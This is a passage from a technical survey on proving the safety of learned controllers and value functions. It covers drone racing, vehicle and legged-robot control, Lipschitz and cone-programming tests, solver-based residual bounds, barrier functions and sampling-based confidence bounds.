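Even with the best actor and an unlimited horizon, the test misses more than a third of the true set. For example, the constant control u = −1 brings the state x = 0.3 to the target under every allowed disturbance, yet the test fails for that state at every horizon, even if the ball shrinks to a single point.

If the disturbance always pushes up with 0.5, the state enters the target at step 203. If it always pushes down with 0.5, the state enters the target at step 74 and has fallen below −2 by step 108. Both trajectories succeed because each reaches the target before it breaks the constraint. Under the definition of the reach-avoid set, trajectories can reach the target at different steps. The test instead requires a single step at which all possible states are in the target and no trajectory has yet broken the constraint. No such step exists here, because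 some trajectories have fallen below −2 long before the last ones reach the target.

Other preset controls do not help. The region between −2 and −1 is 1 wide, so the possible states fit into it only while the deviation is below 0.5. For a single starting point, the deviation stays below 0.5 up to step 69. By then the strongest push has moved the nominal state from 0.3 to only −0.39, still short of the region. The same calculation rules out every state above −0.25. These states make up 30 per cent of the true set, and further training would not recover them.

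Either of two changes to the test would let x = 0.3 pass. The first is to stop following a trajectory once it reaches the target, and x = 0.3 then passes at step 203. The second is to let the controls respond to the disturbance. Suppose the plan uses u = −0.495 and the controller adds −101 times the current deviation from the plan at each step. One step of the system multiplies the deviation by 1.01, and the correction cancels this exactly, leaving only the effect of the latest disturbance, which is at most 0.005. The control stays between −1 and 0.01, within its limits. All possible states from x = 0.3 then stay within 0.005 of the plan and are in the target at step 206.

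### The cone-programming test

The Lipschitz test surrounds the nominal state with a ball, which in several dimensions can be much larger than the set of states the system can reach. For example, suppose a drone moves along a line with position p and speed v, and each step is p′ = p + 0.1v and v′ = v + 0.1u. If the starting state is uncertain by 0.1, then after 30 steps without disturbance the speed is off by at most 0.1 and the position by at most 0.32. The Lipschitz constant of one step is about 1.0512, so the ball's radius grows to about 0.45 in every direction, including speed.

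Li and colleagues' other test keeps more of this structure. It places linear upper and lower bounds on each component of the next state and combines them with the limits on the disturbance and the starting ball. The trajectories that satisfy these bounds and limits form a convex set, which contains every trajectory the real system can follow. At each step, a solver looks for the lowest value of each target and constraint function over this set. If that value is positive, the corresponding condition holds at that step for every disturbed trajectory.

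This requires the global minimum, because a solver that stopped at a local minimum could return a positive value even though a negative value existed elsewhere. Li and colleagues therefore choose functions that make the search a second-order cone program, a convex optimisation problem that standard solvers can solve to its global minimum. They replace the target with a flat-faced region inside it, and the constraint set with a smaller region described by convex quadratic functions. Such functions can describe the space outside an obstacle, even though that space is not convex. For the drone race, the test evaluates six target functions and five constraint functions at each step.

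One of the constraints limits the squared distance between the drones, and here the cone test can be much less conservative than a Lipschitz bound. If the nominal distance is 1 metre and may be off by 0.3 metres, the squared distance is at least 0.49, well above the 0.2 that Li and colleagues require when the drones fly at the same height. A Lipschitz constant has to cover the steepest part of the function. If distances range up to 3 metres, the constant is 6 and the Lipschitz bound is 1 − 6 × 0.3 = −0.8, which is below 0.2, so the Lipschitz test fails.

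Li and colleagues say that the cone test can be less conservative than the Lipschitz test if the replacement regions match the original ones exactly and the convex set lies inside the Lipschitz ball at every step. In the running example the two tests agree because, with one variable and a linear rule, the Lipschitz interval is exactly the set of reachable states. The state x = 0.3 therefore fails the cone test too. Like the Lipschitz test, the cone test relies on preset controls.

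The computation either test needs for a single ball grows only polynomially with the number of state variables and the horizon, but covering a large region can take too many balls. A ball of radius 0.1 in twelve dimensions has a volume of about 1.3 × 10⁻¹², so covering a box with side 1 in every variable takes more than 700 billion balls. At ten tests per second, testing them all would take over 2,000 years. Certifying a large region in advance is therefore realistic only if most variables are held within narrow ranges. Li and colleagues give the area near the gate as an example of a region to certify offline. They also propose running the test during operation, on a ball around the current state.

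### The drone race and the highway

In the drone race, the controlled drone starts behind another drone and has to overtake it on the way through a gate with a radius of 0.3 metres. It succeeds when it is ahead, moving faster in the direction of flight, and within 0.3 metres of the gate's centre both sideways and vertically. It also has to avoid the downward airflow from the other drone's propellers, so it needs more horizontal distance the further below it flies. The controlled drone can accelerate by up to 1 m/s² along each axis. The other drone flies towards the gate under a standard controller, and its acceleration may differ from the expected value by up to 0.1 m/s².

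The highway task, overtaking with oncoming traffic, has ten state variables, compared with twelve in the race.

Li and colleagues compared their policy with three methods that maximise reward under constraints, namely Lagrangian versions of DDPG and SAC, and Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO). CPO failed to converge on the drone race. They drew starting states at random from the learned safe set and from the set that the cone test certified, and measured the share of runs that reached the target safely.

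| Task | Starting states | Li and colleagues | DDPG-Lagrangian | SAC-Lagrangian | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone race | Learned safe set | 0.8889 | 0.6276 | 0.8006 | – |
| Drone race | Certified set | 1.0000 | 0.9673 | 0.9948 | – |
| Highway | Learned safe set | 0.9924 | 0.9430 | 0.9149 | 0.9566 |
| Highway | Certified set | 1.0000 | 0.9111 | 0.8850 | 0.9451 |

Their policy failed in about one race in nine and about one highway run in 130 when it started from the learned safe set, but never when it started from the certified set. The other policies sometimes failed from certified states, and on the highway they failed more often from those states than from the learned set. A certificate therefore shows that particular controls can keep the system safe, but a different controller may not choose them.

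The disturbances in these runs were random, which makes them much easier to withstand than worst-case disturbances. In the running example, suppose the system starts at the false-safe state x = 0.6, with u = −1 and d drawn at random between −0.5 and 0.5 at every step. The disturbances would have to add up to a lasting upward shift of 0.4 to keep the system from the target. But disturbances in opposite directions mostly cancel, and the standard deviation of their combined effect is only about 0.02. A test with random disturbances would therefore almost never reveal that x = 0.6 is false-safe. For the same reason, the failure rate of one in nine probably understates how much of the learned drone set is false-safe.

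The theorem covers the preset controls from the undisturbed simulation, but the table reports success rates for the learned policy, so the perfect scores don't test the theorem in its strict form. The learned policy reads the actual state at each step, so it reacts to the disturbance and departs from the preset controls. This usually helps, but the proof doesn't cover it. The guarantee holds only if the drone applies the certified controls unchanged, at least until a new test succeeds.

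The tests were fast enough for such repeated use. Li and colleagues timed both on 10,000 random states, with horizons of 15 steps for the race and 30 for the highway, and report that they can run in real time at about 10 Hz. Each test covers a ball of radius 0.1, so the certificate still applies to the drone's true state if the estimate of its position and speed is off by less than that radius.

In the hardware flights, the controlled drone overtook the other one from all 50 certified starting states, after Li and colleagues excluded crashes that they attributed to battery and camera faults. They do not say how many crashes there were. Fifty successes could happen by luck even if the true failure rate were a few per cent. The flights mainly test whether the simple model of the drones and the limit on the disturbance fit reality, since the algebra needs no experiment.

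### What the guarantee requires

The certificate no longer depends on the critic, but it does depend on the model and the numbers engineers put into it. The disturbance limit is probably the most delicate of these. Suppose the disturbance in the running example can reach 0.5, but the engineers set the limit at 0.05. The test then certifies x = 0.6 at step 173, although the real disturbance can keep the system away from the target forever. A weak adversary causes the same error during training, and the calculation does not reveal it. Li and colleagues suggest estimating the limit from earlier data or a physical model.

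The Lipschitz constants must likewise be true upper bounds everywhere the trajectories can go, and the linear bounds in the cone test must hold there too. Estimating a Lipschitz constant from sampled pairs of states usually gives too low a value, because the function may be steepest between the samples.

Both tests also need the rule f. Many learned controllers run on systems whose f nobody has written down, and the obvious substitute is a model learned from data. Gupta and Hwang (2020), in *Safety Verification of Model Based Reinforcement Learning Controllers*, train a neural network to predict the system's motion and treat its prediction error as a worst-case disturbance. They then compute all states that a fixed policy can reach from the permitted starting states. If some of these states are unsafe, they trace the motion backwards from the unsafe region and remove the starting states that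 lead there.

The result is a safe subset of starting states for a flawed policy, much like a certified set. However, the method estimates the limit on the prediction error from held-out data, with high confidence but without proof. It also solves a Hamilton-Jacobi equation with level sets, which normally requires a grid and so limits the method to systems with few state variables.

The finite horizon matters less, because a horizon that is too short only makes the certified set smaller. But the guarantee ends when the system reaches the target, and in the running example the controller cannot keep the state there. From x = −1.2, a steady downward disturbance of 0.5 pushes the state below −2 within 77 steps, even if the controller pushes up with full force. Passing the gate may be all that matters in a race, but a robot that has to keep working needs a target where it can remain.

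### Checking during operation

A safety filter can make a similar check every time the task controller proposes an action. It simulates taking that action once and then switching to the learned fallback policy, instead of relying on the critic's sign. The filter allows the action only if the simulated fallback succeeds.

Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac built such a filter for their simulated race car in *ISAACS*. They simulate the fallback without disturbance, then compute a tracking controller that steers the car back towards this planned path. They calculate the set of all states around the path that the car could reach under any allowed disturbance, including a term for the error from treating the car's motion as linear near the path. The filter allows the action if no state in this set is a failure and the tracking controller stays within its limits.

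If a later check fails, the car follows the plan that passed most recently, which was already safe against every allowed disturbance. Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac prove that a successful check with a horizon of H steps keeps the car safe for at least H + 1 steps, and each new success restarts the count. For the guarantee to last indefinitely, the plan must finish in a region where a known controller can keep the car forever.

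Like the calculation that succeeded for x = 0.3, this filter lets the controls respond to the disturbance, so the set of possible states grows more slowly than with a preset list of controls. It checks one measured state at a time, whereas Li and colleagues certify a whole ball of states, so they suggest building their certificate into the filter.

The race car experiments used the true worst-case disturbance from the numerical grid solution, which is a harder test than random disturbances. Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac used 395 starting states from which the task controller alone would break a constraint but the fallback could stay safe. A filter based on the critic's sign kept the car safe in 94 per cent of runs. Simulating the fallback against the learned disturbance raised this to 99 per cent, and the check against all disturbances reached 100 per cent with a horizon of 50 steps, or five seconds.

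The critic-based filter also had no failures once it intervened at values below 0.05 instead of below zero. But such a threshold has no proof behind it, and it has to be tuned, which is difficult before a real system goes into use. The program behind the perfect score deviated slightly from the theorem by enlarging the disturbance limit by 5 per cent to allow for the error of the linear approximation. It is not clear that this always covers the error.

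Measured against the grid solution, the critic had a false-safe rate of 1.4 per cent and a false-unsafe rate of 20.4 per cent. Simulation against the learned disturbance wrongly predicted safety for 12 per cent of the states from which the learned controller fails against the true worst disturbance. A filter that simulates only the learned disturbance would miss that 12 per cent.

### One simulated opponent

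Checking against all disturbances tends to make a filter intervene too often, and the calculation gets harder as state variables are added. For four-legged robots with 36 state variables, *Gameplay Filters* (Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) therefore simulates only one match between the fallback and a learned adversary. An action passes if the simulated robot reaches a stable stance within the horizon without falling.

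A single match would be enough if the learned adversary were the worst opponent, because a strategy that beats the worst opponent also beats every other. Training does not establish that it is, so the filter's prediction is much better informed than the critic's sign but is not a certificate.

Requiring a stable stance at the end still matters a great deal, because a robot can be upright at the end of a short simulation but no longer able to avoid a fall. In simulations by Nguyen and colleagues, the filter with this requirement had no failures at any horizon tested, and a shorter horizon only made the robot less efficient. A filter that just required the robot not to fall within the horizon did worse at short horizons than the task controller alone.

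In physical experiments, people tugged at a robot while it walked. In training, the adversary had applied forces of up to 50 newtons. The robot stayed upright in seven of ten runs with the gameplay filter, in four of ten with a critic-based filter, and in none without a filter. The weakest tug that brought it down with the gameplay filter peaked at 52.7 newtons, just above the training limit. With the critic-based filter, it fell to a tug of 40 newtons, well below the limit. On uneven ground, which was not part of training, the gameplay filter succeeded in all ten runs and the critic-based filter in five. Nguyen and colleagues warn against reading these numbers as a precise comparison, because nobody can repeat the tugs exactly.

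A second type of robot stayed upright in all five runs in which the force remained below 50 newtons. It also did so with its manufacturer's walking controller, so a few runs within the limits do little to distinguish between controllers.

More recent work extends learned filters to larger problems but does not provide certificates of the kind that Li and colleagues compute. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses MAGICS to train a fallback, an opponent and a critic for contests between robots, including one with 62 observed quantities and 12 control inputs. During operation, its filter simulates the opponent's worst action before it lets the robot act. The paper relies on the convergence of MAGICS to a local equilibrium. That convergence is a property of the training process and does not prove that any particular state is safe.

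*Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) is further from the setting in which a certificate is possible, because it trains its filter against an adversary inside a world model, a network that predicts how the robot's surroundings will develop. The rule f is therefore also a learned approximation, and a Lipschitz test could at best prove something about the network's predictions. To reduce the risk of relying on inaccurate predictions, the method ends each simulated trajectory when it enters a region that the training data do not support. It also trains two safety critics and uses the lower of their values, because a single critic tends to overestimate safety.

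## Bounding the critic's error at every state

Tests that follow the learned policy leave the critic out of the proof. Other methods keep the critic and try to prove that its error is small at every state. They replace the average error used in training, which can hide a large error in a small region, with a proven upper bound. They also use the exact best control and worst disturbance instead of those chosen by the actor and the adversary.

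### From the residual to the value error

Write BV_θ for the right-hand side of Li and colleagues' Bellman equation with the critic put in, including the exact maximum over controls and minimum over disturbances. The *residual* at a state is the difference between V_θ and BV_θ there. Suppose that its size is at most ς at every state. The true value function satisfies V = BV, and B is a contraction with factor γ. If ‖·‖ stands for the largest absolute value over all states, then

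‖V_θ − V‖ ≤ ‖V_θ − BV_θ‖ + ‖BV_θ − BV‖ ≤ ς + γ‖V_θ − V‖

and therefore

‖V_θ − V‖ ≤ ς/(1 − γ)

The multiplier is the same as for a fixed pair of policies, but V is now the optimal value function. The residual doesn't depend on the actor or the adversary, so the bound holds even if either is poor. With ε = ς/(1 − γ), the set of states whose learned value is above ε therefore contains no false-safe states.

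In the running example, the critic trained against a weak adversary (d = 0) had zero critic loss, yet it was positive up to 1.0, while the true boundary is 0.5. When the residual is computed with the exact worst disturbance, it reaches about 0.005. For γ = 0.99, this gives an error bound ε of about 0.49. The critic never gives a state more than 0.5, so hardly any states have a value above ε. The bound therefore shows that this critic is useless as evidence of safety, though it does not improve the critic.

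### Finding the exact optimum

The exact maximum is hard to compute when the critic is a network, because V_θ(f(x, u, d)) can rise and fall many times as u changes. Continuous time makes this much easier. The running example approximates the differential equation

ẋ = x + u + d

in steps of 0.01, where ẋ is the rate at which x changes. If the critic has slope p at x, its value along the trajectory changes at the rate p(x + u + d). This rate is linear in u and d, so the best control and the worst disturbance always lie at their limits. For positive p they are u = 1 and d = −0.5, and for negative p they are u = −1 and d = 0.5. In both cases the rate is px + 0.5|p|.

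Solanki, El-Hajj and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Learned via Reinforcement Learning*, use the same simplification to certify a critic. Their value function is an ordinary discounted sum. The controller earns a reward h(x) that is positive inside the target and zero elsewhere, and the value is the largest total that it can collect:

V(x) = max_u ∫₀^∞ e^(−λs) h(x(s)) ds

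The discount rate λ corresponds to a discount factor γ = e^(−λσ) for a time step σ. The value is positive exactly at the states from which the system can reach the target, because even a late, short visit yields some reward. (The paper uses negative "travel costs" instead of rewards, so its true value is never positive.) This formulation has no disturbance and no constraint along the way to the target.

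The value function satisfies

λV(x) = max_u [ h(x) + ∇V(x) · f(x, u) ]

where ∇V lists the slopes of V in each state variable and f now gives the velocity of the state. Adding a constant ε to V raises the left-hand side by λε and leaves the right-hand side unchanged, because the slopes stay the same. A constant value error of ε therefore produces a residual of exactly λε. Conversely, if the residual is at most R everywhere, the value error is at most R/λ. This matches the discrete bound, because over a short step σ the Bellman residual is about σR and 1 − γ is about λσ.

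If the task has a time limit, the network also receives the remaining time as an input, and its output should be zero when no time is left. If it misses zero there by up to ε₀, the value error is at most the larger of R/λ and ε₀. The bound is the larger of the two rather than their sum because discounting shrinks the error from ε₀ as the error from the residual builds up.

All this assumes a formula for the best control. One usually exists if the velocity depends linearly on the control and the control limits form a simple shape such as a box or a ball. For a discrete time step, the controller must choose the control signal over the whole step that gives the best critic value at the end, and a formula for this exists only in special cases. Without a formula, one can require the equation to hold approximately for every control. The proof is still valid, but even a perfect critic then has a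 residual above zero, because poor controls do not satisfy the equation.

### Searching for a violating state

Solanki and colleagues use dReal to prove a limit on the residual. dReal is a solver for *satisfiability modulo theories* (SMT), which means it checks whether any values of the variables satisfy a given formula. They write the trained network as one explicit formula, differentiate it, and use dReal to search for a state in the chosen region where the residual exceeds the limit. If no such state exists, the limit holds throughout the region.

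dReal can rule out infinitely many states at once because it calculates with intervals. It takes a box of states and computes a range that is sure to contain the residual everywhere in the box. If the whole range is below the limit, it discards the box. Otherwise it splits the box and tries again. The computed ranges are often too wide. For x² − x with x between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic gives −1 to 1, while the true range is −0.25 to 0, because the calculation treats the two occurrences of x as independent. A network uses each input many times over, so the solver may need a great many splits.

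If the solver reports that the formula has no solution, this is a proof. If it reports a candidate, that may be a false alarm, because the candidate may break the limit only when the limit is loosened by δ, a small amount the user chooses. Engineers then collect new training samples around the candidate, retrain the network and run the solver again.

This loop need not make the critic more accurate. In the running example, one critic is correct below 0.5 and gives 0.1 to every state from 0.5 upward. Its Bellman error was at most 0.001 for the fixed policies u = −1 and d = 0.5, but with the exact maximum, the error just below 0.5 is almost a hundred times larger. At x = 0.495, the control u = 1 brings the next state above 0.5 under any disturbance, so the right-hand side of the equation is 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.099, while the critic's value at x = 0.495 is about 0.001.

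A solver with the limit 0.001 finds this strip of states, although it is only 0.01 wide. Retraining at x = 0.495 then pulls the critic's value up towards 0.099, away from the true value. The false values above 0.5 do not count as violations, because 0.1 and 0.099 differ by only 0.001. If retraining continues, the false value of 0.1 spreads down to x ≈ 0.09, where the true value is also about 0.1, and the solver finds no more violations.

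The final critic is wrong at more states than the first one, but the certificate is still correct. With ε = 0.001/0.01 = 0.1, the states with a learned value above 0.1 lie between −1.9 and about 0.09. All of them are in the true reach-avoid set, and they make up 80 per cent of it.

Solanki and colleagues use reinforcement learning to generate candidates and the solver to test whether to accept each one. They do not claim that retraining eventually leads to a critic that passes.

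### The double-integrator test

The method's test case is a double integrator, a point moving along a line. Its state is its position and velocity, and the control is an acceleration between −1 and 1. The reward is 0.5 at the centre of the target and falls to zero at a distance of 0.5 from the centre. The discount rate is 1 per second, and the region covers positions and velocities from −2.5 to 2.5.

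The network had two hidden layers of 40 units. Its training loss weighted the usual Bellman error and the residual of the differential equation equally. Training therefore directly reduced the quantity the solver later checked, which makes this network an easier case than a critic from ordinary actor-critic training.

With δ = 10⁻⁸, dReal found no state in the region where the residual exceeded 0.1. Since λ is 1, the bound on the value error is also 0.1. The network differed from a numerical solution by only about 0.01, mostly near the edge of the region and near the curve where the best control switches between its two limits. Solanki and colleagues chose the limit of 0.1 and expect that longer training or richer networks would allow a smaller one. In their earlier paper on this value function, they trained a network with 100 units per layer on the same system and region. It differed from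 the numerical solution by 0.02 on average and by 0.10 at most.

An error of 0.1 is large in this problem, because no true value exceeds 0.5. The *inner set*, whose states provably reach the target, contains only states with a learned value above 0.1. (In the paper's notation, the set excludes every state whose learned value is −0.1 or higher.) A point at rest at position 2.5 needs at least two seconds to reach the target, so its true value is at most 0.5 × e⁻², or about 0.07. A network as accurate as this one gives that state a value below 0.1, so the inner set excludes it.

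The *outer set* is the set of states with a learned value of at least −0.1, and it should contain every state that can reach the target. True values are never negative in this formulation, so if the error bound is correct, every learned value is at least −0.1. The outer set is therefore the whole region, and it would still be with a tighter bound.

The test could not have exposed a false-safe state, because every state has a positive true value. A double integrator can reach the origin from any position and speed, and the test has no time limit. The paper presents the experiment as a demonstration of the complete procedure, and the experiment does show that a solver can handle a small trained network.

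The formulation has a more serious limit for avoidance tasks. Solanki and colleagues point out that it also covers these tasks if the target is a danger zone that the controller tries to stay out of. A positive value then means that the system cannot avoid the zone, and safe states have a value of exactly zero. Any error bound above zero can therefore prove that some states are unsafe, but not that any state is safe.

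### When trajectories leave the region

The contraction argument bounds the error at one state using the error at the next, so it works inside a region only if the next state is also in the region. For the discrete-time version, Solanki and colleagues therefore assume that no control can take the system out of the region within one step. The square in their test violates this assumption. At position 2.5, any positive speed takes the point outside, and a point at position 2 with speed 2 stops only at position 4, even under full braking.

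The test used the continuous-time version, which lacks this assumption. Its proof compares the network with the true value function when no time is left, but it imposes no condition at the sides of the region, where one is necessary. For example, suppose a point moves right at speed 1 whatever the controller does, the region runs from 0 to 1, and there is no target. The true value is then zero. With λ = 1, the equation inside the region is V = V′, where V′ is the slope, and the function 0.2eˣ satisfies it exactly. A solver would therefore find no residual, even though the function wrongly implies that every state reaches a target.

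The false values here depend on even larger values just outside the region. The same was true of the critic in the running example that had zero Bellman error at every state up to 1. Solanki and colleagues mention a boundary term for problems without a time limit, but the query in their test covers only the residual.

Part of the guarantee can be saved if the network's outputs also stay between 0 and 0.5, the range of the true values, which a solver could check. The value error is then at most 0.5 wherever a trajectory leaves the region, and discounting reduces its effect on earlier states. From the origin, full acceleration takes the point out of the square after about 2.24 seconds. The bound at the origin becomes

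0.1 × (1 − e^(−2.24)) + 0.5 × e^(−2.24) ≈ 0.14

instead of 0.1. It gets worse towards the edge, where trajectories leave sooner. The agreement with the numerical solution is also weaker evidence there, because the numerical method in the earlier paper moved departing states back to the edge and so solved a slightly different problem.

### CARe and the price of a tighter limit

A year earlier, Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)*, had combined solver queries and retraining for networks that learn from a known model without reinforcement learning. The method still needs a model when the network is trained with reinforcement learning, because the solver needs a formula for f.

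CARe's value function describes how close the system comes to a given set before a time limit T. It has one sign at states that reach the set and the other sign at states that stay clear of it, so an error bound can prove both kinds of claim. This makes it better suited to avoidance than the travel cost. The method has no discounting, and errors add up over the remaining time. If the network misses the known values at time T by at most ε₁ and its residual is at most ε₂, the value error at time t is at most

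ε₁ + ε₂(T − t)

The time limit also reduces the problem of trajectories that leave the region, because a state is unaffected if all its trajectories stay inside it until T.

To keep the largest residual low, training minimises the average loss plus a share of the largest loss in each batch. After a violation, the program draws 10 per cent of the samples near it. The experiment again used a double integrator, with T = 1 and a single hidden layer of 16 neurons. The program tried to lower the certified error by 10 per cent each time:

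| Error limit | Training before the check | Solver time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 837 s | 1,367 s | certified |
| 0.27 | none | 22 s | violation found |
| 0.27 | 181 s | 2,735 s | certified |
| 0.243 | none | 5,537 s | certified |
| 0.2187 | none | 237 s | violation found |

Further training could not bring even the sampled loss below the last limit, so the lowest certified error was 0.243. This is almost half the size of the function that defines the starting set, which is 0.5 at the set's centre.

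Each 10 per cent reduction in the limit doubled the time a successful proof took. Three proofs are too few to establish a rule, but if the doubling continued, proving a limit of 0.03 would take more than 150 years. Finding a violation is much faster, because the solver can stop at the first one, whereas a proof has to rule out every box. Running the queries in parallel helped, but Solanki and colleagues say that dReal limits the size of the network in practice, since every additional layer or neuron makes the formula more complex.

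The number of state variables matters even more. If each box is a hundredth of the region's width, the solver needs up to 10²⁴ boxes for twelve variables, the same exponential growth as with a grid. It can use larger boxes where the residual is clearly small, which helps most if the network is smooth. Both papers tested only systems with two state variables, few enough to compute the value function directly on a grid. The 2026 paper lists higher dimensions as an important open problem.

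### Checking a barrier condition

Safety does not require an accurate value function. If the task is to stay safe forever, a function h proves it by satisfying two conditions. It must be negative at every failure state, and wherever h(x) ≥ 0, some control must lead to a next state with

h(x′) ≥ (1 − α)h(x)

for a fixed α above 0 and at most 1. The right-hand side is never negative, so the controller can always move to another state with h ≥ 0, and none of these states is a failure. Such an h is a *control barrier function*.

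In the running example with x < 2 as the only constraint, the function h(x) = 0.4 − x satisfies the inequality for the worst disturbance. The algebra for the interval (−2, 0.4) showed that the control u = −1 lowers every state up to 0.4, which raises h. This proves that all states up to 0.4 are safe, even though h does not approximate the value function. The proof does not estimate a value error, so the factor 1/(1 − γ) does not appear in it.

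In *Value Functions as Control Barrier Functions*, Tan, McCarthy and colleagues (2023) asked when a learned value function can serve as h. In their setting, the controller receives a reward of 1 at every step until it fails. For γ = 0.99, a state that can stay safe forever has value 100, and a state that must fail after k steps has value 100 × (1 − 0.99ᵏ). If every state that must fail does so within some fixed number of steps H, subtracting a threshold between 100 × (1 − 0.99ᴴ) and 100 from the value function gives a barrier function.

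They prove that a critic with a value error below γᴴ/(2(1 − γ)) still works for a suitable threshold and α. For H = 10, this allows an error of up to 45 on a scale from 0 to 100. By the contraction bound, a residual below γᴴ/2, or about 0.45, is enough. This tolerance shrinks quickly as H grows, to about 0.003 for H = 504. The running example has no such H, since a state just above 0.5 can take arbitrarily long to reach 2.

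Tan and colleagues trained critics for CartPole, a simulated cart that balances a pole, and estimated *validity*, the share of randomly sampled states that meet both conditions. The Bellman error predicted validity poorly. One version had an average Bellman error of 0.96 and a validity of 60 per cent, while another had an error of 2.09 and a validity of 75 per cent. The best version used a network with a bounded output and extra training on failure states. Its validity was close to 100 per cent, but it still did not prevent every failure when used as a safety filter.

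Tan and colleagues call the measure statistical evidence, not a proof, because it relies on sampled states. In the running example, h(x) = 0.6 − x with α = 0.1 breaks the inequality only between about 0.591 and 0.6. This interval contains 0.2 per cent of the states between −2 and 2, so the validity measured on a random sample would be about 99.8 per cent. Yet the worst disturbance can drive the system past the limit from every state between 0.5 and 0.6. The barrier condition proves safety only if it holds at every state, and establishing that for a network requires the same kind of solver.

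### Repairing the boundary locally

One can correct the value function where it is wrong instead of retraining the whole network after a violation. *Patching Approximately Safe Value Functions Leveraging Local Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Tonkens, Toofanian et al., 2023) does this on a grid of states. The algorithm, HJ-PATCH, starts with the grid points near the boundary of the learned safe set. It can skip points that another method, such as a solver, has already cleared. At each remaining point, it lowers the value if even the best control would let the value fall. It then keeps the points whose value changed, adds their neighbours, and repeats the update on those that lie near the new boundary. It stops when no points are left.

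Suppose the learned safe set in the running example extends up to 0.6, with x < 2 as the only constraint and the worst disturbance included in the update. The repair moves the boundary down towards 0.5, as slowly as the weak controller's boundary moved up during training. If the learned set ends at 0.4, nothing changes, because the system can already stay inside. The algorithm only lowers values, so it removes false-safe states but never recovers false-unsafe ones. Tonkens and colleagues prove that if the algorithm converges, it returns the largest part of the original set in which the system can stay forever.

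The proof covers the grid points, and extending it to the states between them requires a fine grid or an extra safety margin. In a cruise-control problem with two state variables and a fine grid, a value function with a deliberate error near the boundary failed in 51 per cent of test runs. After the repair, none of 100 runs failed, and the algorithm used only 0.85 per cent as many updates as a computation over the whole grid.

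For two quadrotor models, Tonkens and colleagues used coarser grids so that they could still compute the whole grid for comparison. They combined each value function with a task controller that tended to violate the constraints:

| | Four state variables | Six state variables |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe runs, learned value function | 66.1% | 57.3% |
| Unsafe runs, local repair | 4.4% | 0.7% |
| Unsafe runs, whole grid | 2.0% | 16.2% |
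| Updates, local repair | 7.3 million | 16 million |
| Updates, whole grid | 95 million | 1.6 billion |

The remaining failures show that the guarantee does not hold on these coarse grids. With six variables, even computing over the whole grid failed in about one in six runs. The repair still removed most of the failures with about a hundredth of the computation.

With ten grid points per variable, a hundredfold saving allows two more state variables, and with a hundred points it allows one. Tonkens and colleagues likewise estimate a gain of one or two dimensions. That would raise the usual limit of about six variables to seven or eight, compared with twelve in the drone race.

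## Testing sampled trajectories and shrinking the set

Grid computations, solver proofs and coverings with small balls are meant to account for every state, and the computation they require grows steeply with the number of state variables. Random testing avoids this growth but supports a weaker claim. Engineers draw states at random from the learned safe set, run the learned policy from each one in a simulator, and count how often it fails where the critic predicted safety. The number of runs they need depends on how small a failure rate they want to establish and how confident they want to be, but not on the number of state variables.

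### Raising the threshold until no sample fails

In *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability*, Lin and Bansal (2022) use this test to correct the learned set. They developed the method for DeepReach, which trains a network on the differential equation for safety, but the method works with any value function and policy, including a critic and an actor from reinforcement learning.

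The correction relies on a number δ, the highest learned value among all states from which the policy fails. From every state with a learned value above δ, the policy succeeds by definition. Computing δ exactly would require a run from each of infinitely many states, so Lin and Bansal estimate it in rounds:

1. Draw N states at random from those whose learned value is above the current threshold. The first round has no threshold and draws from the whole region.
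2. Run the policy from each state and record whether it fails within the time horizon.
3. If any runs fail, raise the threshold to the highest learned value among the failed states and return to step 1.
4. If none fail, stop and keep the states above the threshold.

This is a form of *scenario optimisation*, which replaces a requirement on infinitely many cases with the same requirement on a random sample and then limits the share of cases that can still violate it. The guarantee has two parameters, the violation level ε and the error probability β. If

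N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + 1)

and the procedure stops, then with probability at least 1 − β, at most a share ε of the states in the final set is unsafe. The probability 1 − β is the confidence, and it covers the risk of an unrepresentative sample.

Lin and Bansal chose ε = 0.001 and β = 10⁻¹⁶, which requires 75,683 runs per round. The procedure usually stopped within three or four rounds. For a simulated car with three state variables that has to avoid a round obstacle, the set learned by a well-trained network lost no volume, and the threshold ended slightly below zero. For three cars that must avoid each other, with nine state variables between them, the correction removed 26 per cent of the learned set. They then ran the policy from a million fresh states in each corrected set. It failed from 32 states in the first case and 5 in the second, although ε = 0.001 would have allowed 1,000.

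The method uses the critic's values only to rank states. If every value is 100 too high, the set stays the same, because the threshold is also 100 higher. The set shrinks only when a failing state ranks above safe ones.

### How many runs support which claim

Suppose that the policy fails from a share p of the states in a set. The chance that N independent samples contain no failure is then (1 − p)^N. For p = 0.01 and N = 688,

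0.99⁶⁸⁸ ≈ 0.00099

If more than 1 per cent of the states failed, the chance of 688 runs without a failure would be less than one in a thousand. In this sense, 688 clean runs support the claim "at most 1 per cent of states fail" at 99.9 per cent confidence. At the same confidence, a limit of 0.1 per cent requires 6,905 clean runs and a limit of 0.01 per cent requires 69,075. Raising the confidence from 99.9 per cent to 1 − 10⁻¹⁶ multiplies the number of runs by only about five.

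By this standard, a small number of trials supports only a weak bound. Li and colleagues' drone flights succeeded in all 50 trials after exclusions, which shows only that the failure rate is at most about 5.8 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, since 0.942⁵⁰ is about 0.05.

The calculation also works when some runs fail. Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, count the failures k among N samples from a given set and look for the smallest ε that satisfies

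Σ_{i=0}^{k} (N choose i) ε^i (1 − ε)^{N−i} ≤ β

The left-hand side is the chance of seeing at most k failures if the unsafe share of the set is exactly ε. If the inequality holds, then with probability at least 1 − β, at most a share ε of the set is unsafe. One failure raises the sample size needed for the 1 per cent claim at 99.9 per cent confidence from 688 to 920. With no failures, the formula reduces to (1 − ε)^N ≤ β, which requires 36,823 runs for the earlier paper's settings, about half as many.

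The confidence applies to one test of a set that the engineers chose beforehand. If they test four thresholds in turn and stop at the first success, the chance of a wrong conclusion is up to four times as large. This lowers the confidence to 99.6 per cent at β = 0.001 and makes no practical difference at β = 10⁻¹⁶.

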